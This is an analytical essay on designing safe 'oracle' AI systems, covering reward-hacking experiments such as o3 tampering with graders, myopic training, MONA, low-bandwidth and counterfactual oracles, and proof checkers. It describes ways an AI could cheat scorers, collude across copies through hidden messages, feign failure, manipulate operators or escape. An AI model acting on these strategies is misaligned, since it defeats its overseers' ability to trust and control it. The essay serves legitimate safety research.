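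Karnofsky's tool therefore works as intended as long as it predicts the effects of the recommended action but not of its own report, and displays results in a fixed format that nobody has optimised for persuasion. A route on a map and a ranked list of chemicals both meet these conditions. A fixed format works badly for answers that need a page of careful explanation, and a superintelligence would give many such answers.

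Branwen accepted that tool AIs are possible but argued that people won't stay content with them. Users would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. Requiring human approval also limits speed. If a trader's approval takes up half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's pace. Eventually, people may contribute only errors. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* puts that turning point at around 2007 in "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs. After that, players increasingly lost through human mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

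The essay's more original claim is that agents will also be better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. Branwen gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so become a tool. This assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also doesn't establish how large the advantage is, and some of the "actions" in the essay's list are harmless. For example, neural networks use a technique called attention to concentrate on the relevant parts of an input. This is a kind of choice, but unlike running an experiment, it affects nothing outside the computation. An oracle could have much of the benefit of choosing how to think while its makers still decided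 what data it received, though it would probably do worse than an agent where the data it lacked mattered most.

Language models give some support to both sides. They answer questions in almost every field, and developers trained the early ones only to predict text, which fits Karnofsky's view that broad ability needn't come with an overriding aim. But Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, released in 2020, could imitate agents after that training alone. Companies now let language models run programs and carry out tasks, as Branwen's essay predicted they would want to.

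### Models that pursue their score

Researchers have repeatedly found trained models pursuing a score at the expense of the task, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Most of the evidence comes from models that can run code. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told models to win against a powerful chess program. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, often altered the files that recorded the board position instead of playing better chess. The instruction was to win, so the models arguably did as they were told.

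METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ruled out that excuse in one set of cases. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3, asked to write a faster program, found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed and returned it as its own. It also interfered with how the program's running time was measured. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this sort of conduct fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

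o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of METR's research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger and more varied set. METR suggested that the difference might arise because models could see the scoring code in the tasks where they cheated most. If so, it supports the premise that a system must know something about its situation before it can go after its score, and hiding the scorer should help. It would be a fragile protection, because a capable model can often guess how a test works.

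A model that learns this kind of cheating can also start to misbehave more widely. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. In about 12% of the trials that tested for sabotage, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

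The 2025 experiments support the argument's claim about scores much more than its claims about resources or easier questions, because each model was trying to do well on its current task. Evidence about resources came in August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, identified convergent instrumental goals in the OpenAI models that had broken into another company's systems in July. Those models had worked to get themselves better internet access, but they were agents, not oracles. An oracle that could only return text would have no files to alter, but a person or another model would still have to grade its text, and the oracle could exploit a grader that can be fooled.

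### Resetting the oracle

If an oracle's goal covers only the current question, it gains nothing by steering its users towards easier ones. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting an oracle after each answer, so that it starts every question in the same state, with no memory of earlier conversations. It therefore can't use memory to track a plan across several conversations.

Resetting the oracle erases its memory but doesn't change its goal. If the ministry's oracle has the objective of minimizing its total loss over all the questions it will ever be asked, each fresh copy will have the same objective and the same reason to give a dull answer about railways. Resetting therefore has to be combined with an objective that covers only one question. Copies might also communicate with each other through published answers. If the ministry publishes today's answer and gives tomorrow's copy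 access to published documents, today's copy can leave a message for tomorrow's in its answer.

The copies could also cooperate without exchanging messages. Each might reason that identical systems will make identical choices, so if it makes the world a little more predictable for later copies, earlier ones will have done the same for it. Even a copy that cares only about its own score would then have reason to cooperate. This requires each copy to treat its choice as settling what every copy does, and it is unclear whether trained systems would reason like that.

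Resets also make the oracle less useful. A doctor can't ask a follow-up question without repeating the whole case, and the oracle can't learn from its mistakes unless developers retrain it.

### Reward confined to one episode

Designers can instead build the short horizon into the reward. Suppose a useful answer about the railway earns 0.8 points, while a dull one earns 0.7 and leads to ten easier questions, each worth an extra 0.05. Over the long run, the dull answer earns 1.2 points and the useful one 0.8. If the episode ends with the present question, the dull answer earns only 0.7, which is less than the useful one.

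*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a strict version of this idea, the boxed myopic agent. A human operator sits with the AI's terminal in a sealed room, reads its messages and types in rewards. The AI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, so anything the AI does to the outside world through the operator happens too late to affect that reward. Computers elsewhere can't increase the reward either, so the AI has no reason to seek them.

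The argument works for an AI that understands this arrangement, but one that learns from experience might misunderstand it. It might conclude, for example, that its reward depends on some event outside the room after the door opens, because that theory fits its past rewards equally well. The design counters this by favouring theories that take less memory to compute. Cohen and his colleagues assume that an accurate theory involving the outside world needs more memory than one confined to the room. Under that assumption, they prove that if the penalty on memory is strong enough, the AI will almost certainly settle on a theory that gives it no reason to influence the outside world. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes its place.

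The proofs are asymptotic, so they describe what happens after enough episodes and give no assurance about the early ones. They also assume an AI that weighs more possible theories of the world than any real computer could. The result is still valuable because it contradicts the claim that every sufficiently intelligent system will seek power, by describing a highly capable system that has nothing to gain outside the room.

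The AI can still have a great deal to gain inside the room. The operator awards the points, so the AI has reason to charm, deceive or frighten the operator into awarding more. It is also indifferent to what happens after the door opens. If an engineer in the room asks for a bridge design, the AI will produce whatever looks best to her, and the bridge may still collapse. She has to enter a reward before she can find out whether it stands. A forecast of next week's share price has the same problem, because nobody can score it until next week. Keeping the episode open until the bridge or the forecast has been tested would make the AI's reward depend on the outside world again.

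The proofs assume an ideal maximiser, but in practice training may not produce a system that pursues the reward its designers chose. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, identify three unavoidable sources of error: a model can't represent every possible solution, it learns from limited data, and training stops before finding the best solution. The limited data matter most when designers want the system to have a short horizon. If, throughout training, useful answers did well for both the current question and later ones, the data can't determine whether the model learned to care about one question or all of them.

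Maier and colleagues go much further. They argue that under strong optimisation such gaps will plausibly lead general-purpose systems to seek capabilities and resist control, and that developers therefore need a firm limit on optimisation. No experiment supports this argument, and it is doubtful that failing to meet an objective exactly would lead to those particular behaviours. An image classifier that mislabels a few insects also fails to meet its objective exactly, but it does not seek capabilities or resist control. Still, their more modest point, that systems do not meet their objectives exactly, makes a short episode an unreliable guarantee. Developers would need to test whether a model trained on single questions really ignores the questions that follow.

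### MONA and approval in advance

Many useful oracles would need more than one step, for example to look up several documents before answering. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a training method meant to keep the system's planning horizon short even then. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to value a step partly for the rewards that come later, so it can learn to set up a trick in one step that earns reward in a later one. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future. The overseer supplies the foresight, and the system has no incentive to plan beyond the current step.

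The researchers tested MONA in three settings designed to make cheating possible. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy, so its reward rose while its code got worse. With MONA, it wrote better tests and its code was more often correct. In the second, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The reward favoured some nationalities, and ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary. MONA prevented that. In the third, a simulated agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. Ordinary training led it to block the camera and push in more boxes, which MONA also prevented.

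These results are promising because the overseer didn't have to detect the cheating. A coded summary can look innocent, but the model is no longer rewarded at the summary stage for making its later decision easier. The experiments used short tasks and tricks that the researchers already understood, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than that it would be enough for a far more capable system.

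The method depends on the overseer judging each step before seeing its results. If the overseer waited to find out which steps led to high scores and approved of those, the system would again have an incentive to set up a trick. But judging in advance prevents the system from learning a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. A chess player trained this way would avoid a brilliant sacrifice if its teacher thought it was a blunder.

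MONA also offers little protection when a system can carry out the whole trick in one step. An oracle that answers in a single message takes only one step, so if its overseer prefers confident wrong answers, it can learn to give them without planning ahead.

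## An oracle limited to short or checkable answers

An oracle that plans no further than its current message can still use that message to sway its reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, alongside their counterfactual oracle, that can only choose from a short list of answers people have already judged safe. Other researchers have tried to make oracles safer by using answers that a machine can check, especially mathematical proofs.

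### A fixed list of answers

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case model, an oracle picks one output from everything it could write. At least one of those outputs, called $e$, would lead people to release the oracle, and escape earns the highest possible reward, so an intelligent oracle chooses $e$. The low-bandwidth design limits the oracle to a list of outputs, $L$. If $e$ is not on the list, the oracle cannot send it, no matter how intelligent it is or how much it would gain by escaping.

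The argument is sound for a single answer as long as the list is safe. Operators can inspect every item, which is easy if the items are "yes" and "no". Alternatively, they can estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones. An $n$-bit message has $2^n$ possible values, so a five-bit limit allows 32 answers. Nobody knows how short a harmful message could be, and the length depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless in reply to "Will it rain tomorrow?" but not in reply to "Is it safe to connect you to the internet?"

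Operators need to consider what they would do with each possible answer, and whether they could accept the result if an enemy had chosen the answer. For example, a city might be willing to accept any of four routes for a new tram line, in which case letting the oracle choose among them risks little but also gains little.

### Picking a share

Suppose the list names five companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

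$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the rank of the chosen share at the end of the week, with 1 as the best. The top share earns $(5-1)/4 = 1$, the second earns 0.75 and the last earns 0.

This formula rewards a good average rank, which is not quite what the operators asked for. Suppose a mining company has a 40% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of coming last, while a water company is sure to come second. The mining company may well be the most likely winner, but naming it gives an average reward of 0.4, while naming the water company gives 0.75. Operators who want the most likely winner should set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for any other. The list of answers and the reward together define the question a low-bandwidth oracle answers, so a careless choice of reward changes that question.

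The reward for each answer must also depend only on that answer, or the oracle could gain by sending a series of messages that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

### When naming an answer makes it right

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the outcome is known, so the answer can still be a self-confirming prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which publication makes no difference to the outcome, or at least none to which answer is best. They call the latter *top answer preserving* and define them by the condition

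$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} E[R(o') \mid o = \varnothing] = \arg\max_{o' \in L} E[R(o')]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is a blank answer, and $\arg\max$ selects the answer with the highest expected reward. The left side is the best answer in a world where the oracle gives a blank answer, and the right side is the best answer once the oracle gives a real one.

A question about which of three bridges will be busiest next month could meet this condition. Suppose the bridges normally carry 60,000, 25,000 and 10,000 cars a day. A forecast that names the busiest might send 5,000 drivers elsewhere, but that bridge would still carry the most traffic. Naming either of the others would only reduce its traffic, so the right answer is the same whichever bridge the forecast names.

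Assuming that naming one company does not affect the share prices of the others, the share question can fail the condition when the list includes a company so small that a few eager investors can move its price.

| Company | Expected rise if the oracle is silent | Expected rise if the oracle names it |
|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 4% | 4.1% |
| Supermarket chain | 3% | 3.2% |
| Small mining company | 1% | 12% |

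If the oracle stays silent, the bank is the best answer. If investors act on what it says, the mining company is a safer choice, because a 12% rise leaves a wide margin for unexpected news, whereas the bank leads the supermarket by only about one point. An oracle that maximises its expected reward will name the mining company and so make it the winner. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst to ask.

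The short list limits the damage because the oracle can only bring about an outcome that somebody wrote down. But operators have to predict how people would react to each possible answer to tell whether a question is top answer preserving. They can probably do that for a question about bridges, but a question about shares would require them to predict how investors will react, which is much of what they wanted the oracle for.

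### Judging a project against a random rival

Many useful questions have no outcome that a computer could look up. A foundation might want to know which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, but if it funds only the one the oracle recommends, it has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that it also fund another project chosen at random from the list. The foundation can then reward the oracle according to how much better the recommended project did, using an entirely subjective judgment of "better". A sufficiently capable oracle could work out what the foundation values without being told.

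Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, describes a simpler version. The foundation funds the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and the oracle earns its reward if the judges prefer its choice after a year. This gives it the same incentive as the share formula. If its choice ranks $r$ among $|L|$ projects, then $|L|-r$ of the other $|L|-1$ are worse, so it beats a random rival with probability $(|L|-r)/(|L|-1)$. The foundation can therefore create this incentive by funding only two projects, instead of funding and ranking them all.

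The judges are the weak point because a team that writes impressive reports can fool them, and an oracle that predicts this has an incentive to recommend such a team. The judges may also favour a project because they know the oracle picked it. The foundation could avoid that bias by not telling them which project the oracle picked. It would still have to vet the list, which has a million projects in the contest's example. At ten minutes per project, this would take one person about 83 working years.

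According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, two entrants shared the prize for the best low-bandwidth question. Wei Dai proposed using the oracle to predict crime, and William_S proposed using it to criticise plans. In William_S's scheme, people with a plan for building a safe AI write down possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one, they pick another at random, and they spend time on both before judging which was more useful. Another entrant wanted to ask, in effect, "What is the most important question I should ask?" and to allow up to 100 words for the reply. A low-bandwidth oracle can't answer that because it chooses from a list of prewritten answers, and nobody has written one for this question. The design's main drawback is that the oracle can't contribute an idea its users never thought of.

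A commenter on *Contest* raised a more worrying problem. Suppose officials list four courses of action, follow the one the oracle names and score the result after a year. If one option would let a hostile AI take power within that year and give the oracle full marks, an oracle that foresaw this would name that option, which could have looked harmless to the officials. A shorter episode leaves less time for such a takeover but rules out questions about outcomes that take longer to appear.

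### Short answers that add up

Operators who trust only five-bit messages may still have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that this is safe only if the operators can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they run the second.

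Engineers looking for a leak in a pipeline 1,024 metres long could split the question between two oracles. The first names a 32-metre section, and the engineers test the pressure there. They then reward that oracle, shut it down and ask the second for the exact metre. A chemist choosing among 1,024 catalysts, numbered in random order, cannot do the same, because no experiment could confirm the first five binary digits of a catalyst's number on their own. She has to wait for both halves of the number before she can score either. This gives the two oracles a chance to collude, each supplying half of a message that gets them both released. Her inspectors may have approved all 32 possible short messages, but they have not checked the 1,024 possible pairs.

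The same problem affects yes-or-no answers. Someone who asks "Is the first bit of the program a 1?" and then asks about each following bit can extract text of any length. Careful operators would have no reason to do this, but a thief who wanted a program for robbing a bank would. A ministry that asks twenty ordinary yes-or-no questions a week will ask about a thousand in a year, and an oracle with a long-term aim could use its answers to lead the ministry step by step towards a policy it would have rejected as a whole. The list does not prevent this. Rewarding the oracle for each answer separately protects the ministry, but that protection fails if separate runs of the oracle cooperate.

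An oracle that is allowed to answer "undetermined" can use that answer to steer people. Suppose a city asks about ten possible sites for a waste plant, all of them geologically stable. The oracle can steer the city toward one site, without saying anything false about the ground, by answering "stable" for that site and "undetermined" for the other nine. The city will then probably build on the site the oracle called stable.

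The time an answer takes can also carry information. To prevent this, Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, proposed a filter that accepts messages only during a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports the result exactly when that period ends.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Short answers are easier for people to vet. For mathematical proofs, a machine can do the vetting. In a formal proof, each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A *proof checker* is a program that checks that every line meets this requirement. The check works even if the author is dishonest, because a step's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why.

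Much mathematical software gives no such assurance. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive oracles for a single domain. These systems can make mistakes because they combine many separate algorithms. Asked to integrate $x^n$, one system returns $x^{n+1}/(n+1)$, which is wrong when $n$ is $-1$, because the formula then divides by zero and the correct answer is a logarithm. Another system simplifies a fraction before solving an equation and so reports a solution at a point where the original fraction is undefined.

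Theorem provers, programs that help people construct and check formal proofs, are more reliable than computer algebra systems but worse at routine algebra. Sarma and Hay give the example of proving that $n^5 \le 5^n$ for every whole number from 5 upwards. Neither kind of program could do this alone, so researchers linked the theorem prover Isabelle, which handled the logical structure, to the algebra system Maple, which multiplied out the expressions. The resulting proof is only as trustworthy as Maple's algebra, unless the prover also verifies each algebraic step, as the HOLCAS system does. Sarma and Hay worry that a superintelligence could exploit errors in an algebra system it used as a component, even if those errors rarely affect ordinary users.

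A proof checker can contain bugs. A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* said that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line checker would have roughly a 10% chance of containing a bug. Most bugs would never let a false proof pass, but a hostile superintelligence would look for one that did.

A program can check whether each line of a particular proof follows the rules, even though Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof within a given system. Another commenter argued that the theorem makes a secure checker impossible, but that confuses checking a proof with finding one.

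### Getting the proof out

Even a valid proof may be dangerous to read. A theorem usually has many proofs, and Christiano pointed out that an AI could choose one that also encodes a threat or some other message meant to win it more influence. The checker would accept the proof because the message doesn't make any step invalid.

The simplest remedy is to let nobody read the proof. The checker reports one bit, for success or failure, and the operators destroy the proof. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who concedes that such a system might work but complains that it is now useless. Its users would learn that a theorem has a proof but not how the proof goes.

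Christiano tried to recover the proof one bit at a time. His operators would put each question to a fresh AI that cared more about its own reward than about harming anyone. They would ask for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on until the checker reported success. Next they would ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0, try 1 if that failed, and settle each later symbol the same way. The result would be the shortest proof the AIs could find and, among those of that length, the first in alphabetical order, so no AI would have been free to choose it. This takes about two questions per symbol, though Christiano thought a cleverer search could extract a proof a trillion symbols long with about 80 questions.

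The scheme is flawed because the checker can verify a proof but can't verify an AI's claim that it found none. Suppose the shortest proof has 900 symbols, and a proof of 1,000 symbols contains a harmful message. The search will reach the harmful proof if every AI asked for a proof of 900 to 999 symbols pretends to have found none. Christiano first replied that each of those AIs would give up its own reward and gain nothing. Commenters argued that the AIs might cooperate anyway by predicting one another's reasoning, and he later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

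*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes making the AI prove its failures too, through an *interactive proof*, in which a checker questions a prover it doesn't trust. Suppose a wine taster claims that two bottles hold different wines, but you can't tell them apart. You secretly toss a coin to choose a bottle, pour from it and ask the taster which it was. If the wines were identical, the taster could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. So after twenty correct answers, you can be almost certain that the wines differ, even though you can't taste the difference yourself.

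Computer scientists have proved that randomised questioning of this kind can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that would take. (This result is known as IP = PSPACE.) One such problem is whether a theorem has a proof shorter than a given length. An AI could not then pass off a refusal as a "no", because it would have to prove the "no" as well.

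The oracle could still decline to prove anything, and the operators couldn't tell whether it was unwilling or unable. By choosing which questions to leave unanswered, it might steer them towards a plan of its own. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this potentially fatal to the approach and suggests fixing the order of questions in advance, or comparing different AIs on problems of varying difficulty. Comparison helps only if people can judge how hard a problem should be for a mind much better than theirs. The prover might also need so much extra computing that the method would be impractical even with a cooperative AI.

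### What the theorem leaves out

A proof checker verifies the theorem as written, which may not be what its author meant. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and its proof is valid, because the programmer didn't also require the output to contain every item in the input. People can spot an omission like this in the requirements for a sorting program. Writing a complete mathematical definition of "a medicine that does no harm" is much harder, and nobody has done it.

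In a related objection, Yudkowsky estimated that if his own institute had always had a perfect machine for proving theorems, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but the institute's AI safety research would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Most of that research is working out which theorems are worth proving. The machine could suggest some, but it would then be choosing what the researchers think about, and its suggestions could include a subtle flaw that gave it influence over later AI designs.

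He judged the machine useless by a very demanding standard, which was whether it could protect the world from other superintelligences. It would be valuable for lesser purposes. Sarma and Hay note that manufacturers already use formal proofs to verify computer chips, because a design error can force an expensive recall. Chips also suit the method because engineers can state exactly what a circuit for multiplication should do.

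The same machine would be useful to criminals. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* lists tasks it could clearly do, including finding flaws in software, breaking encryption, and designing software and hardware to a specification. If someone asks for the key to a hospital's encrypted patient records, a checker can confirm that the key is correct, but not that the person asking has the right to use it.

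## The counterfactual oracle, scored only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, gets a reward only on rare, random occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by choosing words for their effect on a reader. It needs no list of safe answers and doesn't limit how long an answer can be.

1. The operators ask about a quantity $F$ that a computer will later be able to look up, such as a company's share price in three months.
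2. The oracle writes an answer, $o$, which goes into a sealed store.
3. A random draw decides whether this is an *erasure event*. The operators might set the chance at 1%.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and the operators switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. A machine waits three months, looks up the price, scores the answer and ends the episode.

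The oracle must be unable to predict or influence the draw. If it knew that people were about to read its answer, it would have no reason to prefer a true one, because every possible answer would earn zero. If it could rig the draw, it would make sure that people always read its answers, because that would guarantee a score of zero, and under squared error all other scores are negative.

### Why swaying a reader earns nothing

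The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the expected value and $E$ for the erasure event, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E]$$

The oracle can't change $P(E)$, so it can only improve its score in the erased cases. With squared error, that score splits into the same two parts as before:

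$$\mathbb{E}[-(F-o)^2\mid E] = -(o-m)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(F\mid E), \qquad m=\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$$

A forecaster could exploit the second part, the variance, by publishing a forecast that made the event less uncertain. Here nobody has seen $o$, so the variance doesn't depend on it. The oracle can only shrink the first part, and it does best by answering $m$, the value it expects $F$ to have when nobody reads the answer.

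In the example of the bank whose depositors run if they read a frightening forecast, a run is 10% likely if nobody reads anything. In an erasure event, an oracle that answers 10% has an expected loss of 0.09, while one that answers 90% has an expected loss of $0.8^2 + 0.09 = 0.73$. The 90% forecast would come true if people read it, but the oracle would then get no reward. The oracle also gains nothing by writing a message to persuade readers to release it. By the time they read the message, the episode has ended with a reward of zero, and in an erasure event the machine would compare the message with a bank's accounts and give it a very poor score.

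The operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely of several outcomes and its probability, such as which of twelve ports will handle the most grain next year. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a scoring rule under which an honest forecaster's expected score rises with the probability of the outcome it chooses. In one version, the expected score is the square of that probability. Naming a port with a 50% chance scores 0.25 on average, and naming one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, so the oracle names the most likely port and reports its probability honestly.

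### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecasts, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When investors and customers did read them, a company's profit became 70% of its baseline plus 60% of its forecast. A company with a baseline of 6 would do as follows.

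| What investors read | Company's profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| A forecast of 0 | 4.2 |
| A forecast of 6 | 7.8 |
| A forecast of 10.5 | 10.5 |

The network learned only from erasure events. In those events this company always makes 6, so the network learned to answer 6, and its error there fell to zero. When people read the 6, the company makes $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. Further training doesn't correct this, because 6 already earns the highest reward. The only forecast that would still be accurate after people read it is 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that solves $p = 4.2 + 0.6p$.

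Every other company has the same gap in proportion to its size, except the one with a baseline of zero. By the researchers' formula, even a perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of about 19 when people read its forecasts.

The experiment shows which number the design produces, but it hardly tests safety. A network this small couldn't have manipulated anyone. Each company also has only one self-confirming prediction, so even an oracle scored on its published forecasts couldn't have chosen between outcomes.

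The gap matters less when few people act on the answer. If one investor reads a forecast of 6 in private and buys a handful of shares, the company will make very close to 6. The researchers' formula describes a forecast that everybody reads and most people trust.

### Learning from one answer in a hundred

At an erasure rate of 1%, the operators get about one training example for every 100 questions they ask. A ministry that asks 50 questions a week would collect 26 examples a year. If it asks about events three months away, it would also wait three months for each score. Raising the rate to 20% would give it 520 examples a year but leave ten questions a week without an answer.

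The training program also has to ignore the answers that people read. Those answers are scored zero, which under squared error means a perfect forecast, so a program that learned from them would treat 99 of every 100 answers as perfect.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained the design in standard machine-learning terms. In supervised learning, a system answers a question, then adjusts itself according to how far its answer was from a correct one, called the label. On Dai's reading, an erasure event means that the current question has been randomly picked as a training example. The label has to come from a process that the oracle's answer can't affect, so the answer stays sealed until the machine compares it with the label.

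Developers could instead train an oracle on old records, since its forecasts can't have affected events from before it existed, but those records go out of date. If the draw picks training examples from live questions after the oracle has answered them, the examples are a fair sample of what people are asking now. Paul Christiano, whom Dai quotes, called this a formal guarantee that training and use can't differ noticeably, so an oracle that behaves well in training must also behave well in use.

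The guarantee applies only to average performance, though. Repeated bad answers will eventually show up in the erased sample, but a single disastrous answer has a 99% chance of reaching its readers unscored. Dai also warned that an oracle might perform very badly after a sudden change in the world until it had adjusted.

Hospitals face a similar problem with risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of, for example, an emergency admission. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, and many of those patients then stay well. If the hospital updates the score using these results, the new version will rate similar patients as low-risk, and doctors may stop treating them. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes calculating no score for a randomly chosen group of patients and updating the score from them alone. The updated score will be inaccurate if the group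 is too small, but a larger group leaves more patients without the benefit of a score.

The paper defends withholding a useful score from a holdout group of patients on the grounds that this harms only the group's members, whereas the alternatives make the score inaccurate for everybody. It also rules out learning instead from patients whose doctors saw their scores but didn't treat them. Those patients aren't typical, because the doctors had reasons for not treating them. For the same reason, an oracle's operators can't replace erasures with occasions when readers happened to ignore the answer.

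### What people can usefully ask

A forecast of a world in which nobody reads it is sometimes what people need. A city might ask how many residents will need hospital treatment in next week's heatwave. The oracle answers 300, the city opens cooling centres, and only 80 people need treatment. The forecast didn't match the outcome, but officials learned from it how bad things would be if they did nothing. In an erasure event, nobody sees the answer, so the city gets no warning.

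Other questions need more preparation, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors really test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, because otherwise there is no result to score the answer against. So the operators must decide beforehand what they will do after an erasure, and then do it. If they promise a test they don't intend to run, an oracle that detects this will instead predict what they will really do.

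Armstrong's 2019 contest offered $350 for the best question to put to a counterfactual oracle. Entrants had to specify the length of the episode, and Armstrong reminded them that every question needed an automated way of checking the answer. In his own version of the million research projects example, the funder promises that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. With a million teams, the random pair will include the team the oracle named in about two of every million erasures. At a 1% erasure rate, that is once in 50 million questions. An oracle that had to learn from its scores would therefore never answer well, though one that already understood the teams might.

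Dai won the prize. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* praises entries that used the oracle to speed up difficult work by predicting what people would have produced on their own. One of Dai's entries asked for the best posts that would appear during some future period on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety. In an erasure event, the researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the oracle's versions resemble the ones that readers voted to the top. When there is no erasure, the researchers read the oracle's versions right away, saving them months of work.

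This question is a clever choice because its labels take no extra work to produce, but its answers are harder to score securely. Comparing two essays requires a trained language model, which is much easier to fool than a program that subtracts one number from another. Dai suggested falling back on a cruder measure if the model proved insecure. Dai also pointed out in *Counterfactual Oracles* that an oracle that can't predict a person exactly may instead predict someone with almost human abilities but values that no human has. Such an imitation researcher could write a convincing post that recommends something no real researcher would.

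In another entry, Dai proposed asking the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, then carrying out the recommendation automatically. That would turn the oracle into an agent, and nobody would be able to refuse its advice.

### The machine that keeps score

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring machine. Even a simple program that subtracts a forecast from a share price takes the forecast as input, and inputs can make software behave unexpectedly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of Super Mario World, whose players found a sequence of moves that makes the game run any code they like. An oracle that found a similar flaw in its scorer could give itself full marks, and in an erasure event nobody would read the answer that did it.

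Dai at first thought that a simple scorer and a sealed answer made this impossible. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the scorer is a physical machine, not an abstract standard of correctness. He argued that making it very hard to hack has the same problem as building a stronger box, because the system inside is still looking for ways to do harm. Christiano replied that the usual training method, which makes small adjustments to reduce the error on each example, doesn't push a system towards hacking its scorer. He thought the real question was what goal the trained system ends up with.

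Good scores can't show whether an oracle aims for true answers or only for a high score, and the exchange persuaded Dai that even aiming for true answers might not make it safe. An oracle trying to make its answer match the label could do so by breaking out and changing the label. Dai concluded that a safe oracle would have to reduce its error while pretending that it couldn't affect the label, even if it could. He called that a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce one.

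Dai imagined that a hostile AI or government might also seize the scorer and give high marks to answers that served its own ends. An oracle that foresaw this would have a reason to give such answers in advance.

A simple scorer is still useful, because a machine that compares two numbers offers far less to exploit than a person who has to be persuaded, and the operators can inspect it before they ask anything. But Dai thought it wrong or misleading to call the design "safe", as Armstrong and O'Rourke had done, while these problems remained.

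### More than one oracle

When an answer is erased, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the operators from asking another oracle, though that is the obvious remedy. The first oracle's reward depends on what happens after an erasure, so if the operators then consult a replacement, the first oracle will predict a world in which people have read the replacement's answer.

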